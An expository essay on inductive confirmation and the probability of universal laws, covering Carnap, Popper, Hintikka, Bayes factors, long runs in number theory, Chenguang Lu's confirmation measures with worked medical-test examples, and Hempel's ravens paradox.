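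Rudolf Carnap reached the same point from logic. He hoped to derive probabilities from the structure of a language, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* illustrates his favourite method with three ravens, each black or not. The number of black ravens is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and Carnap gives each number a probability of 1/4. He then divides that 1/4 equally among the arrangements that produce the number. "All three are black" has one arrangement and gets 1/4, while each of the three ways of having two black ravens gets 1/12. After two black ravens, the probability that the third is black is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4, which agrees with Laplace's rule. If Carnap had given all eight arrangements equal weight instead, the probability would have stayed at 1/2, because past observations would have had no effect on predictions.

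With N ravens instead of three, the law that they are all black has probability 1/(N + 1), which shrinks to 0 as the population grows. Carnap later included this method in a family whose parameter λ sets the speed of learning. With two kinds of raven, the probability that the next is black, after k black ones among n, is (k + λ/2)/(n + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. If λ is infinite, the probability stays at 1/2 whatever is observed. If λ is 0, a person who has seen one black raven is certain that the next will be black. For every λ above 0, a strict law over an infinite population has probability 0.

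This happens because these methods approach certainty about the next case so slowly. The law's prior is the product of the probabilities that the first raven is black, that the second is black given the first, and so on. Under Laplace's rule, the nth factor falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 1), and infinitely many shortfalls of that size make the product 0. In Jeffreys's model, the shortfall is 1/(n + 1)², and the product converges to 1/2, his prior for the law. Two people can therefore agree closely about the next two ravens even if one gives the law a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 0.

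Carnap was not greatly troubled that a law could have probability 0. He suggested judging a law by the probability that its next instance conforms to it, which can be high even then. An engineer building a bridge needs the laws of mechanics to hold for that bridge, not in every galaxy.

### Popper's argument for zero

Popper's argument that a strict law has zero probability does not depend on a particular formula. Langtry (1977), in *Popper on Induction and Independence*, sets it out step by step. A law is equivalent to an endless list of statements, "raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on, and its probability is the limit of the joint probability of the first n statements as n grows. In this argument, each statement has the same probability p, and the statements are independent, so learning the colour of some ravens does not change the probability for any other. The first n statements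 then have a joint probability of pⁿ. Even if p is 0.99, the joint probability for a thousand ravens is about 1 in 23,000, and unless p is exactly 1, the limit is 0.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that instances are independent. Under that assumption, observing a million black ravens does not make the next one any more likely to be black. Anyone who believes in learning from experience rejects this, so the argument can hardly show them that confirming instances are useless.

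Langtry goes further and derives a contradiction from Popper's premises. "Raven 1 is not black" is logically equivalent to the universal statement "everything identical with raven 1 is not black", so Popper's reasoning gives it probability 0. The same holds for every other raven, so the statement that at least one raven is not black also has probability 0. But the law that all ravens are black has probability 0 too, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Someone could resist the argument by refusing to treat "everything identical with raven 1 is not black" as an ordinary generalisation, and Langtry admits that treating it as one is to some extent controversial.

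A law can still have probability 0 when independence is dropped. Laplace and Carnap both let observed black ravens raise the probability that further ravens will be black, but still give the law probability 0. So Popper's conclusion can be right about a particular prior even though his general argument for it fails.

The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1973 that the logical probability of laws need not be 0. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's obituary, *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, credits him with removing "an essential plank" from falsificationism. That seems too strong, because Popper's asymmetry between refuting and verifying never depended on the claim that laws have a logical probability of 0.

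Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, likewise challenges two of the three assumptions in Popper's main argument. A reply, *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006), defends only a more modest position. It argues that Popper was attacking the idea that a theory's probability is its degree of confirmation, and that for this he needs only some laws to have probability 0 on any finite evidence. It is hard to deny that some do. If a law of physics contains a constant that could take any value in a continuous range, there is one possible law for each value, and at most countably many of them can have a probability above 0. But "all ravens are black" can still have a positive prior.

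### Giving the law a chance

Jeffreys avoids the problem by giving the law a nonzero probability from the start. In 1966 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka found a more systematic way to do this. He first divided the probability among statements about which kinds of thing exist. For ravens these are "there are only black ones", "there are only non-black ones" and "there are both". Suppose each gets 1/3, and suppose that, if there are both, the birdwatcher learns by Laplace's rule. The first black raven rules out the second statement. After n black ravens, the odds of the first statement against the third are n + 1 to 1, as in Jeffreys's model.

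Hintikka also allowed for more caution through a parameter α. In this simple case, the odds on the law after n black ravens become n + 1 to α + 1, so the law is more likely than not once n exceeds α. If α is infinite, the law has probability 0, as in Carnap's systems. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, instead adds a correction rule to Carnap's logic so that laws can have positive probability even when the population is infinite.

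None of these proposals explains why the lump should be a particular size. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* sets out the standard objection that different symmetry arguments yield different priors for the same problem, and no principle decides between them. For example, if ignorance justifies a prior of 1/2 for "all ravens are black", it should also justify 1/2 for "all ravens are white" and for "all ravens are brown". These priors add up to 3/2, but at most one of the three laws can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

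To answer this, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed ranking the possible laws from simplest to most complex and giving them priors such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. Popper objected that this gets the relation between simplicity and probability backwards. "All planets move in circles" is simpler than "all planets move in ellipses", but a circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the simpler law is more specific and cannot be more probable.

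The objection is sound for that pair, but it does not obviously extend to comparing circles with non-circular ellipses, because neither hypothesis implies the other. Popper argued that the non-circular ellipses are still more probable because more possible arrangements of the planets fit them. But this argument counts every arrangement equally, which is the same weighting that ruled out learning from experience in Carnap's example of the three ravens, so it relies on the assumption in dispute.

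Lee and Pawitan prefer not to use a prior. They point out that a probability of 0 expresses ignorance poorly, since it amounts to knowing that the law is false. Their substitute, based on the "confidence" of confidence intervals, gives the law a value of 1 from the first confirming instance and 0 after a counterexample. They describe this value as an estimate that grows more accurate with the evidence. It would be a very odd measure of support, because one black raven would give the law the same value as ten thousand.

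The probability calculus permits either a zero or a positive prior for a strict law. If the prior is zero, neither confirming instances nor counterexamples can change the law's probability. On Popper's view, which assigns strict laws a probability of zero, a white raven therefore refutes "All ravens are black" without lowering its probability.

### Exact hypotheses that no single case refutes

Statisticians have found a related imbalance in cases where no single observation is decisive. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin lands heads exactly half the time, and the alternative that its long-run share of heads is something else. Any run of tosses is possible under either hypothesis. Statisticians compare the two with a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that averages over all the shares the alternative allows.

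According to Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non‐local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, evidence against a false exact hypothesis grows exponentially with sample size under the usual priors, while evidence for a true one grows more slowly than the sample size. Evidence for a true hypothesis typically grows only as the square root of the sample size, according to *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025).

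The coin shows the size of the difference. Let the alternative spread its probability evenly over all shares from 0 to 1:

| Tosses | Bayes factor if exactly half are heads | Bayes factor if 60% are heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 to 1 for the fair coin | about even |
| 1,000 | 25 to 1 for the fair coin | over 20 million to 1 against it |

Raising the odds in favour of a fair coin from 8:1 to 80:1 takes 10,000 tosses. But 60 heads in only 100 tosses are hardly evidence against fairness, so contrary evidence has an advantage only when the sample is large.

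Johnson and Rossell attribute the imbalance to the alternative hypothesis, which usually gives substantial probability to values very close to the exact one. It takes a huge number of tosses, for example, to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time from a fair one. Similarly, the possibility that almost all ravens are black weakens the evidence that all of them are. In Jeffreys's model, the odds on the law grow in proportion to the number of black ravens observed. This is a little faster than for the coin, because the true proportion of black ravens can differ from 100% only by being lower.

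Their remedy is a "non-local" prior, which gives the alternative no weight at the exact value and very little near it. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) reports that with one family of such priors, the evidence for a true exact hypothesis grows as a higher power of the sample size, and with another it grows exponentially in the square root of the sample size. Both rates are still slower than the rate at which evidence grows against a false hypothesis. Whether the remedy is legitimate depends on the subject. A doctor who doesn't care about lowering blood pressure by a thousandth of a unit can reasonably leave such effects out of the alternative, but someone who wants to know whether the effect is exactly zero cannot.

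These results are consistent with the balance of expected changes. Johnson and Rossell consider separately what will happen if the exact hypothesis is true and if it is false. A person who does not know which is the case has to average over both, and her expected posterior still equals her prior.

### Two long runs in mathematics

Mathematics offers much longer runs of confirming instances than ornithology does, and it can sometimes settle whether a law is true. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every whole number N above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to N have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The conjecture holds for every N up to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257, where the numbers with an even number of prime factors outnumber the others by one. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere,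 without producing a counterexample, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one in 1980.

The conjecture has 906,150,255 confirming instances before its first failure. Under Jeffreys's model, the probability that the conjecture was false would have been 1 in 906,150,257 by then.

But the model's assumptions fit this case badly. The model treats each instance as a fresh random draw, whereas moving from N to N + 1 changes the lead by exactly one. If the numbers with an odd count are ahead by 1,000, the conjecture cannot fail at any of the next 999 steps, so checking those steps does not test it. The instances were also checked in order of size, and the first 900 million whole numbers are a very unrepresentative sample of all whole numbers.

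The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, had an even longer record. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single vertical line, apart from a well-understood family. More than 12 trillion zeros had been found to lie on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), an article on ai-today.org. These were again the first ones in order, and some of the quantities that bear on whether a zero could leave the line grow extremely slowly, so checking even 12 trillion zeros did not test those quantities very far.

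On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with AI. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had stated it, and several separately written checkers had accepted the argument. The proof covers every zero, including those that no computation will ever reach, so finding another trillion zeros on the critical line would no longer make the hypothesis more probable.

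## Measures of confirmation for rules that allow exceptions

A proof or a single counterexample can settle a conjecture about whole numbers, but a rule such as "ravens are mostly black" can have counterexamples and still hold. People can only ask how reliable such a rule is, and the answer depends on how they weigh favourable cases against contrary ones. In *Channels’ Confirmation and Predictions’ Confirmation* (2020), Chenguang Lu, who works on information theory at Liaoning Technical University in China, compares eleven confirmation measures and favours three, F, b* and c*. In his view, these show that having fewer counterexamples matters more than having more positive examples, and he concludes that they are compatible with Popper's falsificationism. He reasons that since a strict law must have no counterexamples, a rule with exceptions should have few.

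Popper is right that one more counterexample lowers a good rule's confirmation far more than one more confirming instance raises it. This is because a good rule has few counterexamples, but when a rule is bad, the same measures give more weight to confirming instances.

### What the measures compare

All the measures are formulas in the four counts. In the earlier sample of n = 200 birds, a = 48 ravens were black, b = 30 other birds were black, c = 2 ravens were not black, and d = 120 birds were neither ravens nor black. Five measures matter most for Lu's argument:

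- D = a/(a + c) − (a + b)/n
- LR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]
- F = (LR − 1)/(LR + 1)
- b* = (LR − 1)/max(LR, 1)
- c* = (a − c)/max(a, c)

D, which Lu credits to Carnap, is the posterior probability of a hypothesis minus its prior probability, and LR is a likelihood ratio. For both measures, the hypothesis is "this bird is black" and the evidence is "this bird is a raven". In the sample, 39% of all birds and 96% of ravens are black, so learning that a bird is a raven raises the probability that it is black by 0.57, which is the value of D. Ravens make up 61.5% of the black birds and 1.6% of the others, so LR is about 37.5.

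Lu thinks that writers on confirmation often fail to distinguish two kinds of evidence. The fact that a bird is a raven is evidence about its colour, whereas the evidence for the rule is the whole sample. The five figures measure how well the rule has done so far, not the probability that it is true.

F, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952, and Lu's b* both convert the likelihood ratio (LR) to a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for a ratio of 1. They always rank two samples in the same order. Lu derives b* by treating a positive medical test as a mixture of a definite report of infection, which is true only of infected people, and an empty statement, which is true of everyone. In the mixture that best fits the observed results, the empty statement's share is 1/LR, and b* is the remaining share, 1 − 1/LR.

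His c* depends only on the ravens. When a is at least as large as c, c* equals 1 − c/a, which is the fraction of black ravens left after removing one for each white raven. Here it is 46/48, or about 0.96.

Adding a single bird to the sample shows how each measure weighs the two kinds of case:

| Measure | 48 black ravens, 2 white | One more black raven | One more white raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5700 | 0.5677 | 0.5531 |
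| LR | 37.5 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| F | 0.9481 | 0.9485 | 0.9238 |
| b* | 0.9734 | 0.9736 | 0.9604 |
| c* | 0.9583 | 0.9592 | 0.9375 |

The white raven has a much larger effect than the black raven in every row. D falls even after the black raven, because the extra bird raises the share of black birds among all birds by more than it raises the share among ravens, which was already near 100%. D measures how much knowing that a bird is a raven raises the probability that it is black, not how often ravens are black.

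### Conditions on a good measure

Measures can differ on which of two pieces of evidence is stronger. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche discusses an example from the philosopher Schlesinger. An aircraft inspection finds a flaw that raises the probability of a crash from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the other case, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. D is about 0.01 in both cases, but LR is about ten million for the aircraft and 1.05 for the glider. Schlesinger thought the inspection was obviously the stronger evidence, which counts against D.

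Philosophers have therefore looked for general conditions that a good measure should meet. One set concerns symmetry. Eells and Fitelson, in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support* (2002), showed that some symmetries in degrees of support do not hold in general, which tells against measures that have them. According to Lu, they considered four and wanted only the first:

| Symmetry | What it requires | D in the sample of birds |
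|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "Ravens are black" and "ravens are not black" get opposite grades | 0.57 and −0.57 |
| Evidence | "Ravens are black" and "other birds are black" get opposite grades | 0.57 and −0.19 |
| Commutativity | "Ravens are black" and "black birds are ravens" get the same grade | 0.57 and 0.365 |
| Total | "Ravens are black" and "other birds are not black" get the same grade | 0.57 and 0.19 |

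Commutativity is unwelcome because a commutative measure gives "ravens are black" and "black birds are ravens" the same score. In the sample, nearly every raven is black, but over a third of the black birds are not ravens.

Lu reports that only F, L (the logarithm of LR) and Z (a rescaled version of D) pass this test among nine established measures. D seems to pass as well, because it always has hypothesis symmetry, since the probabilities of "black" and "not black" add up to 1, and the figures in the table show that it lacks the other three symmetries.

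D fails a different condition, monotonicity, which Salvatore Greco and colleagues proposed. It requires that a measure never fall when a or d rises, and never rise when b or c does. D violates it because it fell when the birdwatcher saw another black raven. Two further conditions are normalization, which requires grades to run from −1 to 1, and "logicality", which requires a grade of 1 when there are no counterexamples and −1 when there are no confirming instances. Of the nine established measures, only F and Z meet all these conditions. Lu's b* and c* also meet them.

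These conditions do not end the dispute. Roche considers two hypotheses devised by David Glass and Mark McCartney. Evidence raises the probability of the first from 67% to 99% and that of the second from 10% to 76%. LR is 38 for the first and 28.5 for the second, so it ranks the smaller increase higher. Roche argues that LR is the wrong measure for anyone who takes confirmation to be an increase in probability, on each of four precise versions of that idea. He sees no need to choose among the four, since each captures something about how evidence relates to a hypothesis. A doctor who wants to know how good a test is and one who wants to know whether a patient is ill may therefore need different measures. Lu agrees on this point and has separate measures for the two tasks.

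Lu accepts hypothesis symmetry, but it undermines his claim about counterexamples. A white raven is a counterexample to "ravens are black" and a confirming instance of "ravens are not black". Under hypothesis symmetry, the grades of these two rules are always equal and opposite, so the white raven must lower one by exactly as much as it raises the other. A measure with this symmetry therefore cannot give counterexamples extra weight simply because they are counterexamples. If counterexamples weigh more than confirming instances for one rule, they must weigh less for the opposite rule.

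### Lu's two medical tests

Lu supports his claim with two imaginary tests, each given to 200 infected and 800 uninfected people. The rule is "if a person tests positive, they are infected", so a true positive is a confirming instance and a false positive is a counterexample.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive (a) | 20 | 200 |
| Infected, negative (b) | 180 | 0 |
| Uninfected, positive (c) | 8 | 720 |
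| Uninfected, negative (d) | 792 | 80 |
| LR | 10 | 1.11 |
| F | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| b* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c* | 0.6 | −0.72 |

(Both the preprint and the journal version print 0.8 for the c* of Test 1, but the formula gives (20 − 8)/20, which is 0.6. The slip doesn't affect the ranking.)

Test 1 detects only 10% of infections, but a positive result is good evidence of infection because only 1% of uninfected people test positive. Test 2 detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 90% of uninfected people, so its positive results are very weak evidence. Lu concludes that a high proportion of positive examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high grade. A higher grade, he writes, requires us "to decrease the relative proportion of counterexamples".

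The word "relative" weakens the conclusion considerably, because the relative proportion of counterexamples falls when there are fewer counterexamples or more confirming instances. Dividing the counterexamples by some factor raises b* and c* exactly as much as multiplying the confirming instances by the same factor. If the makers of Test 1 halve its false positives, from 8 to 4, b* rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and c* from 0.6 to 0.8. Both measures rise by the same amounts if they instead double its true positives, from 20 to 40 of the 200 infected people.

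This is hard to see in Lu's comparison because both counts change. Test 2 has ten times as many true positives as Test 1 and ninety times as many false ones, so it would do worse on any measure based on the ratio between the two. A fairer comparison would multiply both of Test 1's counts by ten. A third test with 200 true positives and 80 false ones, among the same thousand people, has a b* of 0.9 and a c* of 0.6, just like Test 1. If having few counterexamples mattered more than having many confirming instances, Test 1 should come out ahead of this third test.

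Lu's point still has some merit, because rates cannot exceed 100%. Test 2 already detects every infection, so the only way to improve its b* is to reduce its false positives. More generally, b* can never be higher than 1 minus the false positive rate, so a test with a 90% false positive rate cannot do better than 0.1 however many infections it detects. A low detection rate sets no such limit. A trustworthy positive result therefore requires a low false positive rate but not a high detection rate. But a corresponding limit applies to the opposite rule, "if a person tests positive, that person is *not* infected". A positive result can be strong evidence against infection only if few infected people test positive, however many uninfected people do.

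### How the other measures rank the two tests

Lu's table of results in *Channels’ Confirmation and Predictions’ Confirmation* covers eleven confirmation measures. Eight of them (D, R, Z, S, L, F, b* and c*) give Test 1 a higher score than Test 2, and only M, C and N reverse the order. These figures suggest that Lu is wrong to say that most confirmation measures lack the feature he has described.

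The score of eight to three is also less informative than it looks, because seven of the eight measures had to rank the two tests the same way. Both tests have the same 200 infected and 800 uninfected people, so the prior probability of infection is 20% in each. D, R, Z and c* all rise with the share of positives who are infected, and L, F and b* all rise with the likelihood ratio. With a fixed prior, Bayes' rule makes that share rise whenever the likelihood ratio does. Of the eight, only S, which compares the share infected among positives with the share among negatives, could have ranked the tests differently.

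The three measures that are higher for Test 2, M, C and N, also rank tests in the same order as one another. With these fixed numbers of infected and uninfected people, all three are proportional to ad − bc, which is 14,400 for Test 1 and 16,000 for Test 2. N is the easiest to interpret because it is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 for Test 1 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for Test 2.

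Test 1 scores lower on N because it misses 180 infections. Each missed infection is a counterexample to the converse rule, "if infected, then positive", though not to "if positive, then infected". For the converse rule, Test 2 has 200 confirming instances and no counterexamples, while Test 1 has 20 confirming instances and 180 counterexamples. N therefore reflects counterexamples to both rules, and which of them matter depends on what the doctor wants to know. Someone screening donated blood would presumably care more about the 180 missed infections than about the 8 false alarms.

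Lu may have meant something narrower, since he links his feature with the logicality condition. Most established measures do not give a rule without counterexamples a grade of exactly 1. D, for instance, gives such a rule only 0.01 if 99% of all cases are B anyway. His remark is correct on that reading, but it concerns the top and bottom of the scale and does not show that counterexamples matter more anywhere in between.

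### Good tests and bad predictions

Lu's third example undermines his claim for F and b*. In it, only 10 of 1,000 people are infected. All 10 test positive, but so do 90 of the 990 uninfected people, so the rule "if positive, then infected" fails nine times out of ten. Yet b* is 0.91 and F is 0.83, both slightly higher than for Test 1, which had 20 confirming instances and 8 counterexamples. The c* of the third example is about −0.89.

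The difference arises because F and b* compare rates. The test detects 100% of infections, and its 90 false positives are only 9% of the 990 uninfected people. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of infection by 11, but this only raises them from 1:99 to 1:9. F and b* measure how good the test is, while c* measures how reliable it is to predict that a person who tests positive is infected. Only c* directly compares the number of counterexamples with the number of confirming instances.

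Lu makes this distinction himself, with a nucleic acid test for COVID-19 that detects half of all infections and gives 5% of uninfected people a positive result. LR is 10 and b* is 0.9 whoever takes the test, but the reliability of a positive result depends on how common the infection is:

| Share infected before the test | b* | Probability of infection after a positive result | c* |
|---|---|---|---|
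| 0.1% | 0.9 | 1% | −0.99 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 53% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 77% | 0.70 |

(Lu's own table gives 0.2% and 19% in the first two rows, but neither his formula nor Bayes' rule yields those figures.)

Lu then applies b* to a problem that doctors in Wuhan faced early in the pandemic. The nucleic acid test missed many infections, so they also used CT scans, and sometimes the two tests disagreed. Lu estimates that CT detected 80% of infections and gave a positive result for 25% of uninfected people. If the nucleic acid test is negative and the scan is positive, the negative result has a b* of 0.47 and the positive one a b* of 0.69. He would therefore diagnose an infection, as the doctors came to do.

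Comparing the two values of b* is equivalent to checking whether the combined evidence raises or lowers the odds of infection. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the negative result multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95 and the positive scan multiplies them by 0.8/0.25, which together raise them by a factor of about 1.7. But with the prior of 25% that Lu assumes elsewhere in the example, the patient's probability of infection is still only 36%. It may well be sensible to treat such a patient as infected because, as Lu says, a missed infection does more harm than a false alarm, but b* does not take the harm from either error into account.

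### How many confirming instances offset one counterexample

The simplest way to compare the two kinds of case is to ask how many confirming instances it takes to make up for one counterexample. Any measure that depends only on the ratio a/c, as c* and the plain frequency a/(a + c) do, gives the same answer. After one more counterexample, k further confirming instances restore the old grade if

**(a + k)/(c + 1) = a/c**

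which gives k = a/c. With 100 black ravens and 10 white ones, an eleventh white raven takes ten more black ones to offset. With 1,000 black ravens and 10 white ones it takes a hundred.

The effects of single cases follow the same pattern. At a = 100 and c = 10, c* is 0.9. One more counterexample lowers it to 0.89, a loss of 0.01, and one more confirming instance raises it to 91/101, a gain of 0.00099. The loss is 10.1 times the gain. When a is greater than c, this ratio is (a + 1)/c for c*, slightly more than the ratio found earlier for the plain frequency, a/c, which is exactly 10 here.

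In his preprint, Lu works out a smaller case with 10 black ravens and 1 white one. Another black raven raises c* from 0.9 to 0.9091. He doesn't give the figure for another white raven, which would lower c* to 0.8, a change eleven times as large.

If the numbers are reversed, so that there are 10 black ravens and 100 white ones, the c* of "ravens are black" is −0.9. One more white raven lowers it by 0.00099, and one more black raven raises it by 0.01, so the confirming instance has about ten times the effect of the counterexample. As with the plain frequency, one more case of the rarer kind has the larger effect, which means that confirming instances have more effect than counterexamples once c exceeds a.

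The expected gain and loss in c* nearly balance, much as the expected changes in a probability do. If the record of 100 black ravens and 10 white ones is a fair guide, the next raven will be black with probability 10/11. The expected gain in c* is then 10/11 × 0.00099, or 0.00090, and the expected loss is 1/11 × 0.01, or 0.00091. The larger effect of a counterexample almost exactly offsets its rarity. For the plain frequency, the expected gain and loss are equal.

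The trade-off is more complicated for F and b*, because the likelihood ratio also depends on b and d. A small increase in c then costs about

**(a/c) × [d/(c + d)] / [b/(a + b)]**

times as much as an equal increase in a gains. For the sample of 200 birds this comes to about 61, although there are only 24 black ravens for each white one. For Test 1 it is 2.75, compared with an a/c of 2.5. Whenever LR is above 1, the figure is higher than a/c, so for rules that do better than chance F and b* are harder on counterexamples than c* is.

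Under F and b*, one more counterexample can have a larger effect than one more confirming instance even when counterexamples are in the majority. Test 2 has 720 false positives and 200 true ones. Another true positive doesn't change b*, because the detection rate is already 100%, while another false positive lowers it slightly. F and b* therefore support Lu's claim more than c* does. But hypothesis symmetry still applies. For the rule "if positive, then *not* infected", the same 720 people are confirming instances, the 200 infected people are counterexamples, and the confirming instances have the effect.

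### Perfect grades and the first exception

Strangely, when there are no counterexamples, more confirming instances cannot raise any of Lu's three favoured measures. If c is 0, c* is 1, whether the birdwatcher has seen one black raven or a million. F and b* are also 1, provided the sample includes some birds that are not black, because the likelihood ratio is then infinite. Similarly, if a is 0, c* is −1, whether the birdwatcher has seen one white raven or a million.

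Roche finds the same fault in LR at the lower end. If the evidence is impossible when the hypothesis is true, LR is 0, whether the evidence has a probability of 1% or 2% when the hypothesis is false. He uses this to correct an argument by José Zalabardo, who held that if two pieces of evidence are equally probable when a hypothesis is true, the one that is less probable when it is false must confirm the hypothesis more. LR does not satisfy that condition when both pieces of evidence are impossible under the hypothesis, because it is 0 for both.

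Lu acknowledges that small samples make the grade unreliable. He requires a large sample of independently selected, representative cases, and suggests that otherwise people should report an interval, such as 0.5 to 1, instead of a single number. He leaves the method for calculating the interval to later work, but the 95% confidence intervals given earlier for the share of ravens that are black provide one. After ten ravens, all black, the lower limit of 0.69 for that share corresponds to a c* of about 0.55. After 1,000 ravens, all black, the interval for c* runs from about 0.996 to 1. Neither record contains a counterexample, so the difference between the intervals comes entirely from the number of confirming instances.

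After a single counterexample, such as a white raven, further black ravens can bring c* arbitrarily close to 1 but never back to 1. This is the closest c* comes to Popper's asymmetry, although a single black raven also permanently rules out a grade of −1.

The size of the drop, however, depends on how many confirming instances came before. If the birdwatcher has seen one black raven, the first white one takes c* from 1 to 0. If she has seen 999, it takes c* from 1 to 0.999, and after a million, the drop is one part in a million. The white raven refutes the strict law "all ravens are black" in all three cases. LR falls from infinity to a finite number, but the corresponding change in F and b* is only a small drop from 1.

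A grade of 0.999 is reasonable for a rule that has failed once in a thousand cases, because someone who relies on it will seldom go wrong, but it would be very misleading for a strict law, which a single failure makes false. In a later overview, *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, Lu (2025) discusses how to judge the quality of communication and prefers the maxim "merit outweighing fault is a virtue" to "absence of fault is a virtue". c* applies the maxim he prefers, whereas a strict law has to meet the other.

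## Which confirming instances count

A white raven refutes "all ravens are black" whether it is the first raven anyone has seen or the millionth. But a black raven can support the law well or hardly at all, and in some circumstances it is evidence against the law. Philosophers have also disagreed for more than eighty years about whether a white shoe supports the law.

### Nicod's criterion and the white shoe

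Jean Nicod's 1924 remark suggests counting black ravens as favourable to the law and ravens of other colours as unfavourable. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, added that anything other than a raven is neutral, and called the result Nicod's criterion. Under this criterion, only the two counts of ravens, a and c, matter.

Hempel noticed that Nicod's criterion makes support depend on wording. "All ravens are black" and "whatever is not black is not a raven" are logically equivalent, because both rule out only a raven that is not black. But by the criterion, a black raven confirms the first statement and is neutral to the second, while a white shoe does the reverse. The law is also equivalent to "any raven that is not black both is and is not a raven". Nothing can both be and not be a raven, so in this wording the law has no possible confirming instances.

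Hempel therefore proposed the *equivalence condition*: whatever confirms a statement also confirms every statement logically equivalent to it. His main argument is that scientists use laws to deduce predictions, and a prediction that follows from one wording of a law also follows from any equivalent wording. Without the condition, evidence could support a law in one wording but not in another, so a scientist could be right to base a prediction on the first and wrong to base the same prediction on the second.

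This condition causes trouble when combined with the favourable half of Nicod's criterion. A white shoe confirms "whatever is not black is not a raven", so it also confirms the equivalent statement "all ravens are black". The philosopher Nelson Goodman joked that this would let people do ornithology indoors. Black shoes confirm the law too, because it is also equivalent to "anything that is or is not a raven is either black or not a raven". Everything except a non-black raven therefore confirms the law.

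Hempel considered blocking the result by reading the law as "all ravens are black, and there are ravens". The law would then no longer be equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which would instead imply that there are non-black things. But scientists treat such pairs as interchangeable, and some laws cover conditions that may never occur. It is also often unclear what the extra clause should be. For the law that anyone who reacts to a certain injection has diphtheria, the clause could be that there are people, people who have had the injection, or people who have reacted to it.

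In a footnote he showed that for laws about pairs of things, a case that fits Nicod's description can even refute the law. His example is abstract, but the same point can be made with a law about liking: "for any x and y, if x and y do not both like each other, then x likes y and y does not like x". Suppose Ann likes Bob, and Bob does not like Ann. With Ann as x and Bob as y, the "if" part and the "then" part are both true, so the pair looks like a confirming instance. With Bob as x and Ann as y, the "if" part is still true but the "then" part is false, so the same pair refutes the law. The law is logically equivalent to "everyone likes everyone".

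### Accepting the result

Hempel's response to the white shoe was to accept that it confirms the law. He thought it seems absurd because people bring in something they already know. Fitelson (2006), in *The Paradox of Confirmation*, separates two claims:

- An object about which nothing was known turns out to be neither black nor a raven, and this confirms that all ravens are black.
- An object already known not to be a raven turns out not to be black, and this confirms that all ravens are black.

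The second claim seems false. A shoe cannot be a counterexample, so its colour is irrelevant. The first is much less clearly false, because an unknown object might have been a white raven, and finding that it isn't one rules out a possible counterexample. People who imagine a white shoe probably imagine knowing it is a shoe before they notice its colour.

This is a good diagnosis, but it contradicts Hempel's own theory of confirmation. In that theory, roughly, evidence confirms a law if the evidence implies that the law holds for the objects it mentions. The report "this is not a raven" implies "if this is a raven, it is black", whatever else the observer knows about the object. So if the shoe confirms the law in the first case, it must also confirm it in the second. The contradiction arises because Hempel's theory does not allow background knowledge to cancel support. Fitelson reports that,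 as far as he knows, he and James Hawthorne were the first to point it out in print, in 2006.

### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians measure support by changes in probability, which allows background knowledge to cancel the support an instance would otherwise give. Most of them accept that a white shoe confirms the law that all ravens are black, but try to show that it does so far less than a black raven does.

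Suppose that one object in a million is a raven and that 90% of objects are not black. The law that all ravens are black starts with a probability of 50%, and if it is false, a fifth of ravens are not black. Someone picks an object at random from all objects. Picking a black raven is 1.25 times as probable if the law is true as if it is false, so it raises the law's probability from 50% to 55.6%. Picking a non-black object that is not a raven raises it to 50.000006%.

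According to Fitelson, the usual argument relies on three assumptions: that there are more non-black things than ravens, that the truth of the law makes no difference to the proportion of things that are ravens, and that it makes no difference to the proportion that are not black. The first is plainly true. The third is odd, because if ravens that might have been white are black instead, the number of non-black things can stay the same only if there are extra non-black things elsewhere, such as more white shoes.

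Crupi describes a more natural alternative, due to Mat Coakley, which assumes that the number of ravens and the number of black things other than ravens are both independent of the law that all ravens are black. The number of non-black things other than ravens is then also independent of the law, so a white shoe is equally probable whether the law is true or false. Observing a black raven still confirms the law, but observing a white shoe is not evidence for or against it.

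So whether the shoe confirms the law slightly or not at all depends on a fairly obscure assumption about how many non-black things there would be if some ravens were white. Peter Vranas showed in 2004 that something very close to the third assumption is needed to get the answer "slightly", at least if the law is not too improbable at the start, and he argued that Bayesians had given no good reason for it. Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid the problem by comparing the two observations without saying whether the shoe confirms the law. A black raven leaves the law more probable than a white shoe does if there are more non-black things than ravens, and if learning that an object is a raven supports the law at least as well as learning that it is not black.

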